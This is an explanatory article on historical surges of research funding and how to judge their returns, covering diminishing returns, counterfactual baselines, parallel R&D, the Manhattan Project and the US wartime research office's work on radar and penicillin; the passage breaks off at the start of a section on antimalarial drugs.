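# Historical surges of funding into a single scientific problem and their returns

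## What a funding surge is and how its return can be judged

A funding surge is a rise in spending on one scientific problem or field to at least about twice its former level within a few years. Governments have paid for most of the famous ones, sometimes alongside philanthropies. The United States built an atomic bomb this way during the Second World War and put astronauts on the Moon in 1969. It later spent heavily on cancer, energy technology (after the 1973 oil embargo), HIV, the human genome and COVID-19 vaccines. Some of these programs reached their goal in a few years, but others cost as much or more and people still disagreed decades later about what they had achieved.

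Interest in past funding surges comes largely from people who want a new one. In 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for a campaign against cancer modeled on the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" (quoted in Kantor and Whalley 2023, *Moonshot*). In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted down, by 256 to 172, an amendment for a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" (Congressional Research Service, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*). Such proposals assume that quickly increasing spending on a problem produces progress on it. That assumption matters to anyone who wants to multiply spending on a young field, such as AI safety research, and past surges are the best test of it.

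Stine (2009), who wrote that comparison for Congress, put the three best-known American surges on one scale. (R&D is research and development.)

| Program | Cost in 2008 dollars | Duration | Peak-year share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 fiscal years | 0.4% |
| Apollo program, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 fiscal years | 0.4% |
| Federal energy technology R&D, peak years, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | 6 fiscal years | 0.1% |
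| Federal energy technology R&D, whole period, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 fiscal years | 0.1% |

At its height, the energy program spent about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo and more than the Manhattan Project's $4 billion. Yet Stine notes that most observers regard it as the least successful of the three. Budget size evidently does not determine a program's success. Stine attributes much of the difference to the programs' goals. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, concrete goals, while the energy program's goal was neither single nor concrete.

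### Average and marginal return

The average return on a program is its total results divided by its total spending. The marginal return is the extra result from the last unit of spending. A funder deciding whether to double a budget needs to know the marginal return, but the story of a famous success shows at best the average.

Suppose that progress in some field grows as the square root of spending, and that $100 million buys 10 units of it. Then $200 million buys about 14.1 units, so doubling the budget yields 41% more progress. The average return drops from 10 units per $100 million to 7.1, and the marginal return drops further, because the second $100 million buys only 4.1 units. Measured for one additional dollar, the marginal return under this rule is half the average at every level of spending. Doubling progress takes four times the money, and ten times the money brings a little over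 three times the progress.

Economists call this pattern, in which the marginal return falls as spending rises, diminishing returns. The second $100 million can still be worth spending. If each unit of progress is worth $50 million, the 4.1 units it buys are worth $205 million. But a program's average return can be high even when another dollar would buy almost no progress.

One reason to expect diminishing returns is that funders with any skill pay for the most promising projects first. Another is that rapid growth brings adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding or shrinking research quickly instead of slowly.

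The square root is only an assumption, though it has some support. In *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, Wagner-Döbler (2001) found that a square-root law fitted publication data from the early phases of nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. Later phases fitted a logarithmic law, with more steeply diminishing returns. Under that law, each doubling of effort adds the same amount, so going from 200 researchers to 400 gains no more than going from 100 to 200. If this pattern holds generally, a surge into a young field should lose less to diminishing returns than a surge into a mature one. But these data measure effort as manpower, and modern research budgets also pay for much else.

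Studies of individual scientists also find diminishing returns. Mongeon (2016) followed 12,720 researchers in Québec and found that concentrating money on an elite generally brought diminishing marginal returns in both the number of papers and their impact. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* estimates that the elasticity of papers to a researcher's total funding at one leading American institution is about 0.33, so doubling the money yields about 26% more papers, with slightly lower average quality. Returns may diminish less for a whole field than for an individual, since a surge can also bring in new people.

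For research as a whole, a short formula gives the average. Clancy, in *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, takes it from the economists Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers:

benefit per dollar = g / (s × r)

Here g is the yearly growth of income per person, s is the share of GDP spent on research and on the investment that puts new ideas to use, and r is the interest rate. One year's spending of s raises income by g in every later year, and a permanent gain of g is worth g/r today. With growth at 1.8%, spending at 6.5% and interest at 5%, each dollar returns about $5.50. This estimate depends on the assumption that all growth comes from research and investment. Clancy uses studies of particular programs to estimate the return on an additional dollar of government spending. Together, these studies suggest a return of $2 to $5, or 36% to 93% of the average.

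The financial crisis made one of those studies possible. The 2009 stimulus act gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of a yearly budget of $25–30 billion. Some of this money went to marginal projects, which reviewers had judged worthy but the regular budget could not cover. *Project Selection in NIH* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2014) compared them with projects from the regular budget and found that their publications had 13.8% less impact, measured by citations, per dollar. The marginal projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the most-cited 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing.

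A loss of 14% is mild, but the stimulus raised the agency's spending by only about a fifth for two years, and this part of it drew on proposals that scientists had already written. It would be rash to apply the figure to a budget that triples. Clancy doubts that research spending could rise tenfold and still earn a good return, and acknowledges that there is no good evidence on very large changes. Historical surges are the closest thing to such evidence, though they are messy.

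Returns can also fall over time without any increase in the budget, because researchers use up the easier ideas. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but the research effort behind those doublings has grown nearly twentyfold, according to an OECD review. A long program's results may therefore worsen for reasons that have little to do with how fast its budget grew.

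### What a surge can buy

Funding can produce the result itself, bring it sooner, make it more likely, or create spillovers, which are benefits outside the problem the research was meant to solve.

Acceleration is how much earlier a result arrived than it would have without the surge. If a treatment is worth $10 billion a year to patients and a surge brings it forward by three years, the surge has produced $30 billion of benefit, however long doctors go on using the treatment. Crediting the surge with the later years as well would overstate its return, unless the treatment would never have been developed otherwise.

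When funding improves the chance of success, that benefit is harder to see afterward. The Manhattan Project built plants for two bomb fuels, enriched uranium and plutonium, because its leaders did not know which they could produce effectively. This was parallel funding, which means paying for several competing approaches to one goal at the same time. If two independent approaches each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 75% chance that at least one will work. If the first one works, the second looks like waste, but it is fairer to judge the funding by the odds when the money was spent.

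A program can do very well on one of these counts and poorly on another. In 1961 President Kennedy asked for a Moon landing before the end of the decade, and Apollo achieved it in July 1969. Its spillovers look far less impressive. Kantor and Whalley (2025) conclude that the program had only modest economic effects. In a 2023 draft of the paper, they found that each dollar paid to NASA contractors raised local manufacturing output by about $1.60, much as ordinary government spending does, and they detected no productivity gain among neighboring firms. They ask whether economic growth is a good reason for such a program. They do not claim to have settled whether the space race was worth it, Astronomy magazine reports.

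During the Second World War, a temporary US agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities for military research, including work on radar and penicillin. In *America, Jump-started*, Gross and Sampat (2020) found that by 1970 the places and technologies with the heaviest funding produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those with none. The contrast with Apollo is only rough, because patents and manufacturing productivity measure different things. Neither result could be inferred from whether the program had met its official goal.

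### The missing comparison

Every one of these returns depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the surge. This can't be observed, and it is unusually hard to estimate for surges. Governments tend to pick problems that already look urgent or ripe, where progress might have come anyway. The crisis that prompts the funding also changes much else. High oil prices in the 1970s, for example, gave private firms their own reasons to work on energy, whatever the US government did. Delays make the effect of a surge harder to isolate, because other funding and other people's ideas arrive in the meantime. *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending* (Popp, 2015) found lags of up to ten years between public funding for alternative energy and the resulting papers.

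Comparing a country that had a surge with a rival that had none, or a smaller one, is weak evidence on its own, because rivals copy, spy and race, so their pace is partly a response to the surge. Gross and Sampat use a stronger version of this comparison. They measure how much more American patenting grew in heavily funded technologies than in lightly funded ones, then subtract the same gap abroad. This removes the effect of anything that favored a field such as electronics everywhere, or that favored American invention in all fields. In the most heavily funded quarter of technologies, US patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting by 1970, and the two had shown no such divergence before the war. The method cannot remove the effect of a later force that helped those technologies only in America. The most obvious candidate is Cold War military research, and Gross and Sampat argue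 that the growth benefited from it but did not depend on it.

Other studies compare funded fields or places with the rest of the same country. Because funders choose promising candidates, the places that got money may have been growing already. To get around this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA estimates of Soviet space technology as a list of what a space program needs, then searched American patents from before 1958 for the counties and industries that already specialized in those technologies. Because the list describes the Soviet program, it does not reflect NASA's preferences among American firms. They could then test whether these counties and industries grew faster than others once the space race began, having grown at about the same rate before.

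Such a design measures only differences between counties, so it misses the benefits of a discovery that helped every county equally. Kantor and Whalley therefore treat their estimate of technological spillovers as a likely lower bound, since it also omits NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers, the spread of technology abroad, and everything outside manufacturing. The design can also overstate the national return if inventors simply move to where the money is, because one county's gain is then another's loss. Inventors did move toward the space industries, but Kantor and Whalley conclude that they didn't move enough to make the local effect a bad guide to the national one.

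Forecasts made at the time are a third kind of baseline, and the only one that gives dates directly. For *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 28 vaccine experts between 23 June and 5 July 2020, asking when a COVID-19 vaccine would reach various milestones. According to McGill University, the average best guess for the first results from a field trial of at least 5,000 people was March 2021, and the average soonest date was December 2020. The first such results came in November 2020.

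The gap between March and November shows only that events went better than informed people expected. It does not measure how much the surge sped up the vaccine, because the experts already knew that governments were spending heavily and that three candidates had entered the last phase of testing, and their forecast reflected much of the surge. Measuring the acceleration would require an estimate of when a vaccine would have come with ordinary funding, which the survey did not include.

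Forecasts of this kind are also unstable. In late April 2020, forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would have an approved vaccine, with doses for 25 million people, before April 2021; UnHerd later reported that they had raised this to 49%. A Center for Global Development model estimated a 50% chance of a vaccine fit for approval by the end of April 2021, but its results changed greatly under more optimistic or pessimistic assumptions. An acceleration measured against any one of these forecasts can be wrong by months because of the baseline alone.

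### Four questions to ask of any surge

We can ask the same questions about each case, but no single method of judging returns works for a bomb, a drug and a solar panel, and their results share no common unit.

Technical readiness is the extent to which the basic science a goal needs is already known when the surge begins. Money spent on building something scientists already understand may bring quite different returns from money spent on finding out how something works.

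An assessment of what a funding surge bought has to consider separately the result, when it came, the odds of achieving it, and the spillovers. It also has to state which counterfactual it compares them with.

The return on a funding surge depends partly on what was limiting progress. If it was money, more of it should have helped. If it was trained people, factories, or the months a clinical trial takes, extra money may have raised prices or funded weaker projects. Popp looked for signs of adjustment costs after large funding increases in alternative energy research, and found that each extra million dollars still produced one or two papers, with no drop in the rate. There was also some evidence that the papers' quality fell, which a count of papers alone would not show.

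In all three programs that Stine compared, funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly. Such a decline can leave the people and laboratories that a surge has assembled without support they still need, or it can come when they no longer need it. The wartime research office closed at the end of the war, but patenting in the clusters it had funded was still growing faster than elsewhere in 1970.

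## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

When President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction for an atomic bomb on 28 December 1942, physicists had known for four years that uranium atoms could split, and they had good theoretical reasons to expect a bomb to work. But they lacked a way to make enough fissile material for one, and most of the project's money went into that problem.

### What physicists knew before the money came

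In Berlin, just before Christmas 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that the process, which Frisch named fission, released enormous energy. Fission also released more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Such a reaction could supply power if controlled and would explode if unchecked.

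By March 1940 American physicists had shown that slow neutrons split only one isotope, or form, of uranium. This isotope, uranium-235, makes up one part in 140 of the natural metal. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so the two are extremely hard to separate. A bomb would also need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test for one. The US government's first payment for this research, in February 1940, was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010).

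British work changed the American view. In May 1941 an American committee reported that a bomb was impossible before 1945. That July the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that a bomb could work using fast neutrons. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Another American review that November put the critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction, at between 2 and 100 kilograms.

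In the summer of 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered leading theorists at Berkeley. Lewis (2021) recounts in *Trinity by the Numbers* that within two days they considered the fission bomb a "settled issue", and some of the discussion moved on to the hydrogen bomb. But their calculations implied that a fission bomb might need up to six times the critical mass of some earlier estimates.

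On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in a "pile" (an early reactor) that contained 400 tons of graphite and ran at half a watt. The chemical company DuPont had received instructions on 1 December to start designing and building plutonium facilities, so the project had committed to producing plutonium before the experiment confirmed that a chain reaction was possible.

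Technical readiness was high but uneven. Physicists still did not know how much fuel a bomb needed, or whether plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg had identified only in February 1941, gave off enough neutrons when it split. Some of these scientific questions could be settled only with material from the new plants. The engineering problems looked at least as hard. One enrichment method required a membrane with millions of submicroscopic holes per square inch, which nobody could make. Separating plutonium meant scaling up a laboratory procedure by a factor of about a billion.

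### Where the money went

Early estimates of the cost were far too low. The November 1941 review put the cost of separating enough uranium at $50–100 million. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. By December 1942 the request to Roosevelt itemized $500 million. The final cost was $2.2 billion, almost fifteen times the $148 million estimate. That ratio slightly exaggerates the error, since the final figure covers two more years, but by mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, enough to use up the $148 million in six weeks.

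Some of the increase came from unsettled physics. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that a bomb would need three times as much fuel as previously estimated, and General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the project, agreed to double the size of one of the enrichment plants.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives a breakdown of the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945.

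| Site or purpose | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| – of which the gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% |
| – of which the electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
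| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% |

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, points out that about 80% of the project's spending went on plants to make bomb fuel, and he argues that the bomb was more an industrial project than a scientific one. Los Alamos, the separate budget line for research and the research laboratory at Oak Ridge together accounted for only 9% of the total.

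This probably understates the research. To save time, Groves and his advisers skipped the pilot plants that normally come between a laboratory and a factory, so contractors had to debug unproven processes in full-size plants. At the electromagnetic plant, vacuum tanks leaked and moved out of line, and the magnet coils shorted out. Groves shut down its first production unit in December 1943. In a slower program, much of the spending on these problems would have been recorded as development.

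According to Gosling, by the spring of 1942 the project had plenty of money but was short of time, skilled workers and materials. Copper was so scarce that the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets. Groves told the Chicago scientists that even wrong decisions were better than none, and that they should pursue more than one approach if no design stood out. The skipped pilot plants and the repairs were adjustment costs that the project accepted to save months.

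Brookings divides the cost up to August 1945, about $20 billion in 1996 dollars, among the four bombs produced, giving $5 billion each. About 73% of the spending was for "plant" rather than "operations". Wellerstein's source does not define the terms, but he takes "plant" to mean construction and other start-up costs. Another bomb must therefore have cost far less than $5 billion, though he found that nobody really kept track of the figure. Such high start-up costs are nearly the reverse of diminishing returns. Under the square-root rule, half the money would have bought 71% of the progress, but half of an enrichment plant might have produced no bomb.

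The plants also outlasted the surge. In 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the work and kept making weapons. The project also had civilian benefits. The experimental reactor at Oak Ridge produced a radioactive isotope for medical use in August 1946, and Lewis traces part of the postwar growth of scientific computing to physicists who had learned the value of organized calculation at Los Alamos.

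### Competing ways to make bomb fuel

In May 1942 the scientists overseeing the program could not identify a front-runner among four methods, so they recommended pursuing all four.

- **Electromagnetic separation** sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more. With the equipment of 1940, one machine would have needed 27,000 years to separate a single gram.
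- **Gaseous diffusion** pushes a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes slightly more easily.
- **The centrifuge** spins the gas, so that the heavier isotope moves outward.
- **The pile** turns some of the common uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it without separating isotopes.

Expert opinion about the best method of enriching uranium kept changing. The MAUD Committee had backed gaseous diffusion and dismissed the rest. In the autumn of 1942 the electromagnetic method was ahead, and the scientists considered relying on it alone until James Conant, the president of Harvard, dissuaded them. Weeks later a review committee put gaseous diffusion first again and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. The centrifuge had received much of the early money,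 but its parts kept failing and the project canceled it in November 1942. It could not be made ready in time for the war, but *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) notes that it later became the preferred method of low-income nations.

No single plant did all the enrichment. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no adequate barrier in mid-1944, and Groves had already reduced its role to partial enrichment. The electromagnetic plant ran months late. In April 1944 Oppenheimer suggested liquid thermal diffusion to Groves, a method that the project had passed over and that Philip Abelson was developing for the navy. It separates uranium isotopes between a hot wall and a cold one. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to start up a plant with 2,142 columns. The plant cost $16 million, under 1% of the project's spending. By the spring of 1945 the project was using the formerly rival methods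 in sequence, with the electromagnetic plant finishing uranium that the two diffusion plants had partly enriched.

Hanford's first reactor started in September 1944 and shut down within two days because xenon, a by-product, was absorbing the neutrons. DuPont's engineers had installed many extra fuel tubes, although some scientists complained that this was too cautious. The operators filled those tubes, which raised the power enough to overcome the xenon.

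### The plutonium gun fails

Los Alamos at first strongly preferred a gun design, which would fire one piece of fuel into another so that together they exceeded the critical mass. The laboratory planned guns for both uranium and plutonium. The alternative, implosion, would use explosives around a ball of fuel to squeeze it until it became critical. Implosion looked much harder, and Seth Neddermeyer's early tests of it had low priority. Interest grew after the mathematician John von Neumann suggested in late 1943 that a faster implosion would need less fuel and could use plutonium of lower purity.

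The first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor reached Los Alamos in April 1944, according to *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (Morgan, 2021). Emilio Segrè measured how often its atoms split spontaneously, without a neutron striking them. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) reports that the rate was five times higher than expected. The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when ordinary plutonium left in a reactor absorbs another neutron. Stray neutrons from the plutonium-240 would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb's two pieces of plutonium would melt before they met. Seaborg had warned of this possibility, but only the tests on reactor-made plutonium showed how serious it was.

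The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944. Three days later Oppenheimer ordered "all possible priority" for implosion, but insisted that the uranium gun lose nothing essential (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). On 14 August he formally established two new divisions, one under Robert Bacher for the physics of the weapon and another under George Kistiakowsky for its explosives. Conant sent every scientist he could spare from Chicago and Oak Ridge. On 16 July 1945, the team successfully tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert.

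Implosion preserved the supply of later bombs but did not bring the first one any sooner. The uranium gun was already on course for its deadline of 1 August 1945, and that weapon destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August without a prior full-scale test. In August 1944 Groves could promise only one or two more uranium gun bombs before the end of 1945, and the physicist Norman Ramsey warned that so few would probably have little military effect. Only implosion made Hanford's plutonium usable during the war, in the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945.

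The uranium route protected the project's schedule. If the project had relied on plutonium alone, its schedule in the summer of 1944 would have depended entirely on a design that Gosling describes as a long shot.

### When another route is worth its cost

If each of several independent routes has a 0.4 chance of success, the chance that all n routes fail is 0.6^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.4 with one route, 0.64 with two, and 0.784 with three. The second route adds 0.24 and the third only 0.144.

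If the only goal is for at least one route to succeed, adding a route is worthwhile when the probability of success it adds, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds its cost. If each route has an independent 0.4 chance of working and costs $500 million, roughly what each of the two big enrichment plants cost, the first is worth funding when success is worth more than $1.25 billion. The threshold rises to about $2.1 billion for the second route and about $3.5 billion for the third. The 0.4 is only illustrative, because nobody can now determine the true odds in 1942.

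Speed matters as well as success. In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson worked through an example about fighter aircraft, which Scherer retells. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then reveal whether the design is good (probability 0.4), needing another $50 million and 20 months, or poor, needing $100 million and 50 months. The air force develops one good design if it has any and a poor one otherwise. Nelson's assumptions give these expected values:

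| Prototypes | Chance of a good design | Total cost | Time | Cost with delay at $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | 0.64 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | 0.784 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | 0.870 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype pays for itself, because it often spares the air force an expensive poor design. The third costs a little more than it saves but shortens the work by about four months, so it is worthwhile if saving a month is worth more than about $650,000. The fourth is worthwhile only if saving a month is worth more than about $2.2 million. Nelson values a month at $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best number.

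Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. If the air force builds a second prototype only when the first proves poor, and a third only when the second does, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Parallel funding therefore mainly saves time, and its value depends on how much is lost with each month of delay.

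These sums also assume that the routes fail independently, but all the routes to the bomb would have been useless in wartime if the critical mass had turned out to be several tons. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that a bomb is feasible, and that each route then has a 0.5 chance of working. One route still succeeds with probability 0.4, but two raise the probability only to 0.6 and three to 0.7, and no number of routes can raise it above 0.8. But routes can be worth more than the formula implies if they help one another, as the enrichment plants did. In *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom add that running approaches side by side gives managers better information for choosing between them and keeps their options open.

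In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier version of his analysis, Nelson (1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the advance sought is large, nobody can tell which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The implosion work fits these conditions well. All of Los Alamos cost less than a fifth as much as Hanford, and a modest research effort at the laboratory made Hanford's output usable in the war.

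The enrichment plants meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because the project built its alternatives at full size. Only a very high value on saving time could justify that. Brookings estimates that the war cost the United States about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, so an average month of war cost more than three times as much as the entire bomb project. Shortening the war by a few weeks would therefore have saved more money than the project cost. This comparison leaves out the lives at stake, including those the bombs took, and does not settle whether the bombs shortened the war.

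### What the rival programs show about timing

Fear of a German bomb drove the American program, but that fear was misplaced. The German effort never involved more than 70 scientists, only 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water*. The Germans were still trying to achieve a chain reaction when American forces reached them, more than two years after Fermi had succeeded.

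Accounts differ on why the Germans fell so far behind. In an article quoted in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020), Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations with Frisch led to the MAUD report, thought that the Germans had never carefully estimated the critical size and so overestimated the difficulty. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016), a defense of the program's leading physicist, agrees that he made no precise calculation but presents this as restraint. It dates the government's decision to abandon the bomb project to 1942. Wellerstein considers the physics less important than the fact that Germany never came close to industrial production.

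The German case is good evidence that knowing about fission was not enough to produce a bomb by 1945. We can't use it to estimate how long a slower American program would have taken, because Germany gave up the goal and left no finishing date to compare.

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans on the theory of the bomb, but Britain was fighting for survival and lacked the spare industry to build the plants, so it sent scientists to the American project instead. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, seven years after the United States. That gap is a poor measure of how much the American funding sped up the bomb, since those scientists had learned much from the American work and Britain had different priorities after the war.

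The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had been passing nuclear information to Soviet scientists since 1942. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed that a bomb would work and gave the Soviet government an urgent reason to want one. Without the American surge, a Soviet bomb would probably have come later than 1949. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have been the most likely country to build the first bomb, four years is a reasonable minimum estimate of how much sooner the surge produced one.

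The weak point in this comparison is that the United States might have built a bomb at a more ordinary pace after the war, perhaps before 1949, and no rival's record can rule that out. Its own record before the surge gives only a hint. In July 1941, just before the MAUD findings arrived, American reviewers supported continuing the research for scientific reasons but could not promise any immediate application.

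## The US wartime research office, 1940 to 1945, and its long-run effects

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency, ran the scientific side of the atomic program until the army took over in May 1943. It spent $19 million on that work, out of $536 million on research overall. In *Organizing Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2020) put the overall figure at nearly $8 billion in 2020 dollars, between ten and a hundred times what the whole federal government had been spending on science. The agency's spending rose from $6.2 million in its first year to $142.5 million in its third.

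In June 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, Vannevar Bush, an engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, brought President Roosevelt a one-page proposal that led to a committee for weapons research. In June 1941 Roosevelt enlarged the committee into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) and added a Committee on Medical Research.

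### How the office worked

OSRD started from military problems. For weapons, its specialists met with officers who knew what was going wrong in the field, then drafted plans and suggested contractors. A committee voted on the plans each week, and Bush made the final decision. The medical committee instead announced what the services needed and invited proposals, which panels of outside researchers graded. Both branches mostly applied existing science because there was no time to wait for new science.

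The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid universities and firms to do nearly all of its research under contract, an arrangement the US government had hardly ever used before. A typical contract named a problem and a date for the final report but left the method to the researchers. It ran for about six months, and OSRD renewed it if the work was going well. A project could pass review within a week, and researchers usually started work weeks or months before the contract was signed.

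The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) intended its contractors to neither make nor lose money. It paid their direct costs plus overhead, which it at first set at 50% of labor costs for universities and 100% for firms. OSRD accountants later found that about half of the largest contractors had been paid too much and a tenth had been paid too little.

Several companies refused to sign the research office's first contracts, which let the government decide who would own any invention. The companies would be lending their best staff and might lose the rights to inventions they were already close to making. The revised terms let a firm patent its inventions and gave the government a free license for military use. The government kept the original terms for medical research and for the big university laboratories it funded.

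The office managed the work closely. It circulated progress reports, ended weak projects and exchanged results with Britain through an office in London. One division found manufacturers to make trial batches. Another sent scientists to the front, because military testers working without them often misused new devices or drew the wrong conclusions.

Bush and his colleagues put speed ahead of spreading the money around. MIT alone received 23% of the research spending, and ten universities received 61%.

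### Radar

Physicists knew before the war that they could locate an aircraft by bouncing radio waves off it, but they lacked a source powerful enough to do this at short wavelengths. British scientists had one, the cavity magnetron, and showed it to the Americans in the autumn of 1940. Bush's committee soon voted to create the Radiation Laboratory at MIT, and it began work on 10 November. By January 1941 its staff were tracking planes over Boston from the roof.

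For two years the laboratory concentrated on the core technology. From 1943 it put more effort into engineering and production, and exchanged staff with the manufacturers. It employed over 4,000 people at its peak. OSRD kept most of the work in one place because the parts of a radar set have to work together. It moved only separable problems elsewhere, such as jamming enemy radar, which went to Harvard. OSRD could concentrate on one method because radar's basic principle was settled, whereas the bomb project had to back several at once.

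The program produced more than 100 radar systems. As with the bomb, research cost far less than production. By 1945 the military had bought over $3 billion of radar equipment, while the contracts that OSRD's radar division authorized from 1943 onward came to about $105 million.

MIT claimed in 1946 that the laboratory had advanced its field by 25 years in five. This is the host institution's own assessment, and there is no obvious way to check it. Britain had also supplied the crucial component before the American surge began, so only the progress that followed can be credited to the surge.

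### Penicillin from mold and from chemistry

Alexander Fleming reported in 1929 that a mold produced a substance, penicillin, that stopped bacteria from growing, but few people took notice. By August 1940 a team at Oxford under Howard Florey had shown that penicillin protected infected mice. They could not make enough for proper trials in people or get British drug companies to help. In the summer of 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley went to the United States for help.

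Staff at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, already knew how to grow mold throughout a deep tank instead of only on the surface of a liquid. They fed the mold corn steep liquor, a waste product of making cornstarch, which greatly increased the output of penicillin. They also tried other strains, and one from a moldy cantaloupe yielded six times as much as Fleming's, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Pfizer had been making citric acid from mold since 1919, as *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* recounts. So by 1941 penicillin was a promising drug and industry could ferment mold, but nobody had used industrial fermentation to make penicillin on a large scale.

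OSRD spent only about a fifth as much on penicillin as on atomic fission. The medical committee contributed to fermentation mainly by persuading reluctant companies to take part, passing results among them and helping them obtain waivers from antitrust law. It also ran the clinical testing, which eventually covered more than 10,000 patients. A separate agency, the War Production Board, then approached 175 possible producers, chose about 20 and helped them get equipment. Private firms put up nearly three quarters of the $30 million spent on plants, though the government let them write off the cost quickly against tax. Swann (1983), in *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II*, counts thirteen companies that built plants entirely at their own expense.

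In 1942 firms made about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat about 40 patients at roughly a million units each. Monthly output reached 117.5 billion units in June 1944 and nearly 650 billion a year later, enough for about 650,000 patients. The cost of 100,000 units fell from $20 to less than $1.

Germany is a rough guide to what might have happened without such an effort. Short (2021), in *Antibacterial Warfare*, reports that German work began as early as 1942, but by the Normandy landings in June 1944 Germany had produced only enough penicillin to dust on superficial wounds. The comparison probably overstates the American program's effect, because German doctors were committed to sulfa drugs, an older class of antibacterials, and had less reason to hurry.

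The medical committee had expected chemical synthesis to work better than growing penicillin from mold. Fermentation gave low yields of a very impure product, and as late as April 1944 a pound of pure penicillin reportedly cost about $45,000 to make. Some chemists promised a synthetic version within months. In late 1943 OSRD drew up contracts for work on synthesis, and the program came to include nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture. Several leading companies were already doing this work, so their contracts provided no money and only set out how the companies would share results and license patents.

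Synthesizing penicillin turned out to be much harder than expected. Chemists first had to know its structure. In late 1943 Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain at Oxford proposed that it contained an unusual ring of four atoms. Chemists at Merck could not confirm this, and British and American molds turned out to be producing different forms of penicillin. X-ray studies settled the structure in January 1945. By December there was still no practical process, and the government withdrew its support. John Sheehan at MIT completed the first full synthesis in 1957.

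The wartime attempt to synthesize penicillin was a sensible bet that failed. Bush said of fermentation that "synthesis may make all this obsolete, but it may not," and in 1943 nobody could have known which. Besides using money, the attempt may have delayed fermentation, the route that worked, whereas in the usual analysis of parallel funding an extra route can only improve the odds of success. A cheap synthetic drug could have made fermentation plants worthless, and fear of this allegedly slowed investment in them. The synthesis research later helped chemists develop the partly synthetic penicillins of the 1950s.

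### Drugs against malaria

When Japan seized Java in 1942, the United States lost nearly all its supply of quinine, the standard treatment for malaria. Atabrine, a substitute invented in Germany, was already on sale, but soldiers avoided the American version because it discolored their skin, upset their stomachs and was said to cause a loss of virility.

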